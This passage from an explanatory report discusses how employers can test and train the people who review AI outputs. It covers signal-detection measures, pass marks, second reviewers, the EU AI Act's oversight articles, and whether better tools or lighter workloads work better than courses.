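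Before the first test, the company writes down what will count as failure. Under one simple rule, the course fails unless the whole 95% interval for the gain in d′ is above zero. The course also fails if trained people accept more errors with at least 90% confidence than the control group does, and the difference is larger than chance would explain. If average confidence clearly rises without a clear gain in d′, the company stops using the course to qualify people for sign-off.

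This rule is strict. The interval would extend about 0.21 on either side of the estimate, so a measured gain of 0.15 would fail even though the course might well be helping. If the course fails, the company can't yet rely on it but can repeat the trial with more people. The opposite rule, keeping the course until someone proves it useless, would let almost any course pass a small trial.

### Passing a person, and what to do when only confidence rises

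Even when a trial shows that a course works on average, each trainee still needs to pass a test, and the pass mark has to allow for luck. Suppose a company wants anyone who approves outputs alone to catch at least 60% of errors, and tests them on 100 planted errors. If the pass mark is 70, someone whose true rate is 60% will pass about one time in 40. Someone with a true rate of 75% will pass about nine times in ten, but someone at 70% will fail nearly half the time. The company also needs to limit false alarms and retakes. Someone with a true rate of 60% has about a 12% chance of passing at least one of five such tests.

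A trainee who finishes training more confident but no better at finding errors shouldn't get authority to approve outputs alone. They can still review outputs and flag problems, because their flags are as useful as before.

Their approvals need a second reviewer who doesn't see the first verdict. If two people each catch 44% of errors and either can stop an output, together they could catch up to 69%, but they could also stop up to 19% of correct outputs. They would probably catch fewer than 69%, because errors that one person misses are often hard for the other to spot too.

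The employer shouldn't send that reviewer only the outputs the trainee feels unsure about, because the course may have removed the trainee's doubts without removing the mistakes. In the earlier model of a course that only scales up people's impressions, of every 100 answers, 18 are wrong but the trainee is sure of them, and none of those 18 would get a second review. The employer can avoid much of this problem by sending the outputs that rank lowest in the trainee's confidence, plus some approvals chosen at random.

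If most trainees still fail, the employer should change the task. It could divide long outputs into separate claims with links to their sources, or have overseers record their own answer before they see the AI's. It could also delay the AI's actions so someone can reverse them. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that human oversight may be impossible in some settings. In those settings, the employer has to restrict what the AI may do and stop counting the human check as a safeguard.

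### When overseers become too doubtful

When an employer tries to correct overconfidence by making its overseers more doubtful, the effect depends on whether they come to doubt the AI or themselves. Those who doubt the AI may reject good outputs, as the Estonian pupils did after their lesson, while those who doubt themselves may accept bad ones. In Cohen and colleagues' puzzles, people who were less sure of their own answers switched to the AI's more readily. Ma and colleagues suspect that someone who is right but unsure is more likely to accept an AI's wrong answer. A course that mainly makes people doubt themselves could therefore leave them catching fewer errors.

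Overseers who doubt themselves may also stop reporting problems. The phishing studies have mixed results on whether people with higher self-efficacy report more. But false alarms can discourage overseers too, because most of their flags will be wrong when errors are rare, as Dana's were. If her manager told her about each false alarm without explaining that this was normal, she could easily conclude that she was bad at the job and flag less.

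The employer can reduce this risk by telling overseers how many false alarms it expects and inviting them to flag outputs they are unsure about. It should also check the response criterion, c, at each retest. If c has risen while d′ has stayed the same, overseers have only become more reluctant to flag outputs.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Articles 4, 14 and 26 of the European Union's AI Act cover overseers' knowledge and competence. Article 4 originally required organisations that provide or use AI systems to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, weakened this duty. Organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they don't have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". According to the regulation's preamble, strict obligations did not suit every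 organisation and were a particular burden on smaller ones.

Articles 14 and 26 apply to high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems so that overseers can understand what the system can and can't do, and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much, known as automation bias. The *Article 26* page states that organisations using the systems must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and give them the necessary support.

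The 2026 regulation left the wording of both articles unchanged but postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The rules generally won't apply to systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

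None of the three articles requires an employer to measure how many errors its overseers catch. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has officially said that Article 4 creates no obligation to measure employees' knowledge of AI. It was referring to the older, stricter wording, so the case for such an obligation is even weaker now. Article 26 comes closest to requiring a test, because an employer can hardly know that someone has the necessary competence without testing them. But it doesn't specify one, and an employer might try to satisfy it with a certificate of attendance.

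Awareness of automation bias is also a low standard. The Estonian pupils who read about ChatGPT's failures still accepted almost half of its wrong answers. The European think tank interface wrote in a 2026 policy brief that nobody has published evidence of an AI literacy programme achieving what Article 4 requires. It argues that how much workers need to know should depend on their role, and that employers need a way to measure that knowledge. The Commission could recommend planted-error tests in its guidelines on Articles 14 and 26 without any change to the law.

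### Whether training is the right remedy

Some researchers would put less weight on training. Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight depends on technology, time and clear responsibilities as well as people's skills. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. A course mainly supplies knowledge, but Faas and colleagues cite a list of four things an overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own behaviour (which exhaustion can undermine) and the motivation to do the job properly.

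Even a good course can be pointless if people have too much to check. If checking one exam answer properly takes two minutes, the participants in Faas and colleagues' workshops had time for only ten of the 82. Someone who picked ten at random, checked them perfectly and accepted the rest would catch about 12% of the errors on average.

The best experimental evidence for improving the tools comes from *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 184 people answered 20 logic puzzles alone, then saw advice, supposedly from an AI, labelled with high, medium or low confidence. The advice was right half the time. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label was a good guide (high confidence on right advice, low on wrong) and by only 2 points when it was misleading. People whose first answer was wrong usually accepted right advice if it was labelled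 high confidence and rejected it if it was labelled low. The warning banners in the first Zurich phishing trial also cut clicks far more than any phishing course did.

Both results probably overstate how well the tools work. The company put its banners only on test emails, and Fregosi and colleagues always paired each puzzle with the same advice, so the puzzles with misleading labels may have been harder to correct. In a test with 94 people, Ma and colleagues also found that showing an AI's confidence scores made no significant difference to accuracy. People who saw the scores accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones, even though the scores were a fair guide to whether the AI was right.

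Confidence labels also help only as far as the AI's confidence is accurate, and Li and Steyvers cite evidence that language models are often overconfident. An employer that buys a system usually can't correct its overconfidence, but it can teach overseers to allow for it. Li and Steyvers' participants learned to do this in 50 rounds. If software can settle a question, for example by rerunning a calculation or finding a quotation in its source, the employer should probably build that check before it pays for a training course.

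No experiment described here has compared a course with better tools or a lighter workload for the same overseers. The company's trial could test a lighter workload by adding a third group of 55 people who take the unrelated lesson and then have twice as long for each summary, both at work and in the later tests. If this group's d′ rises more than the course group's, the company would do better to spend its training budget on more reviewers.
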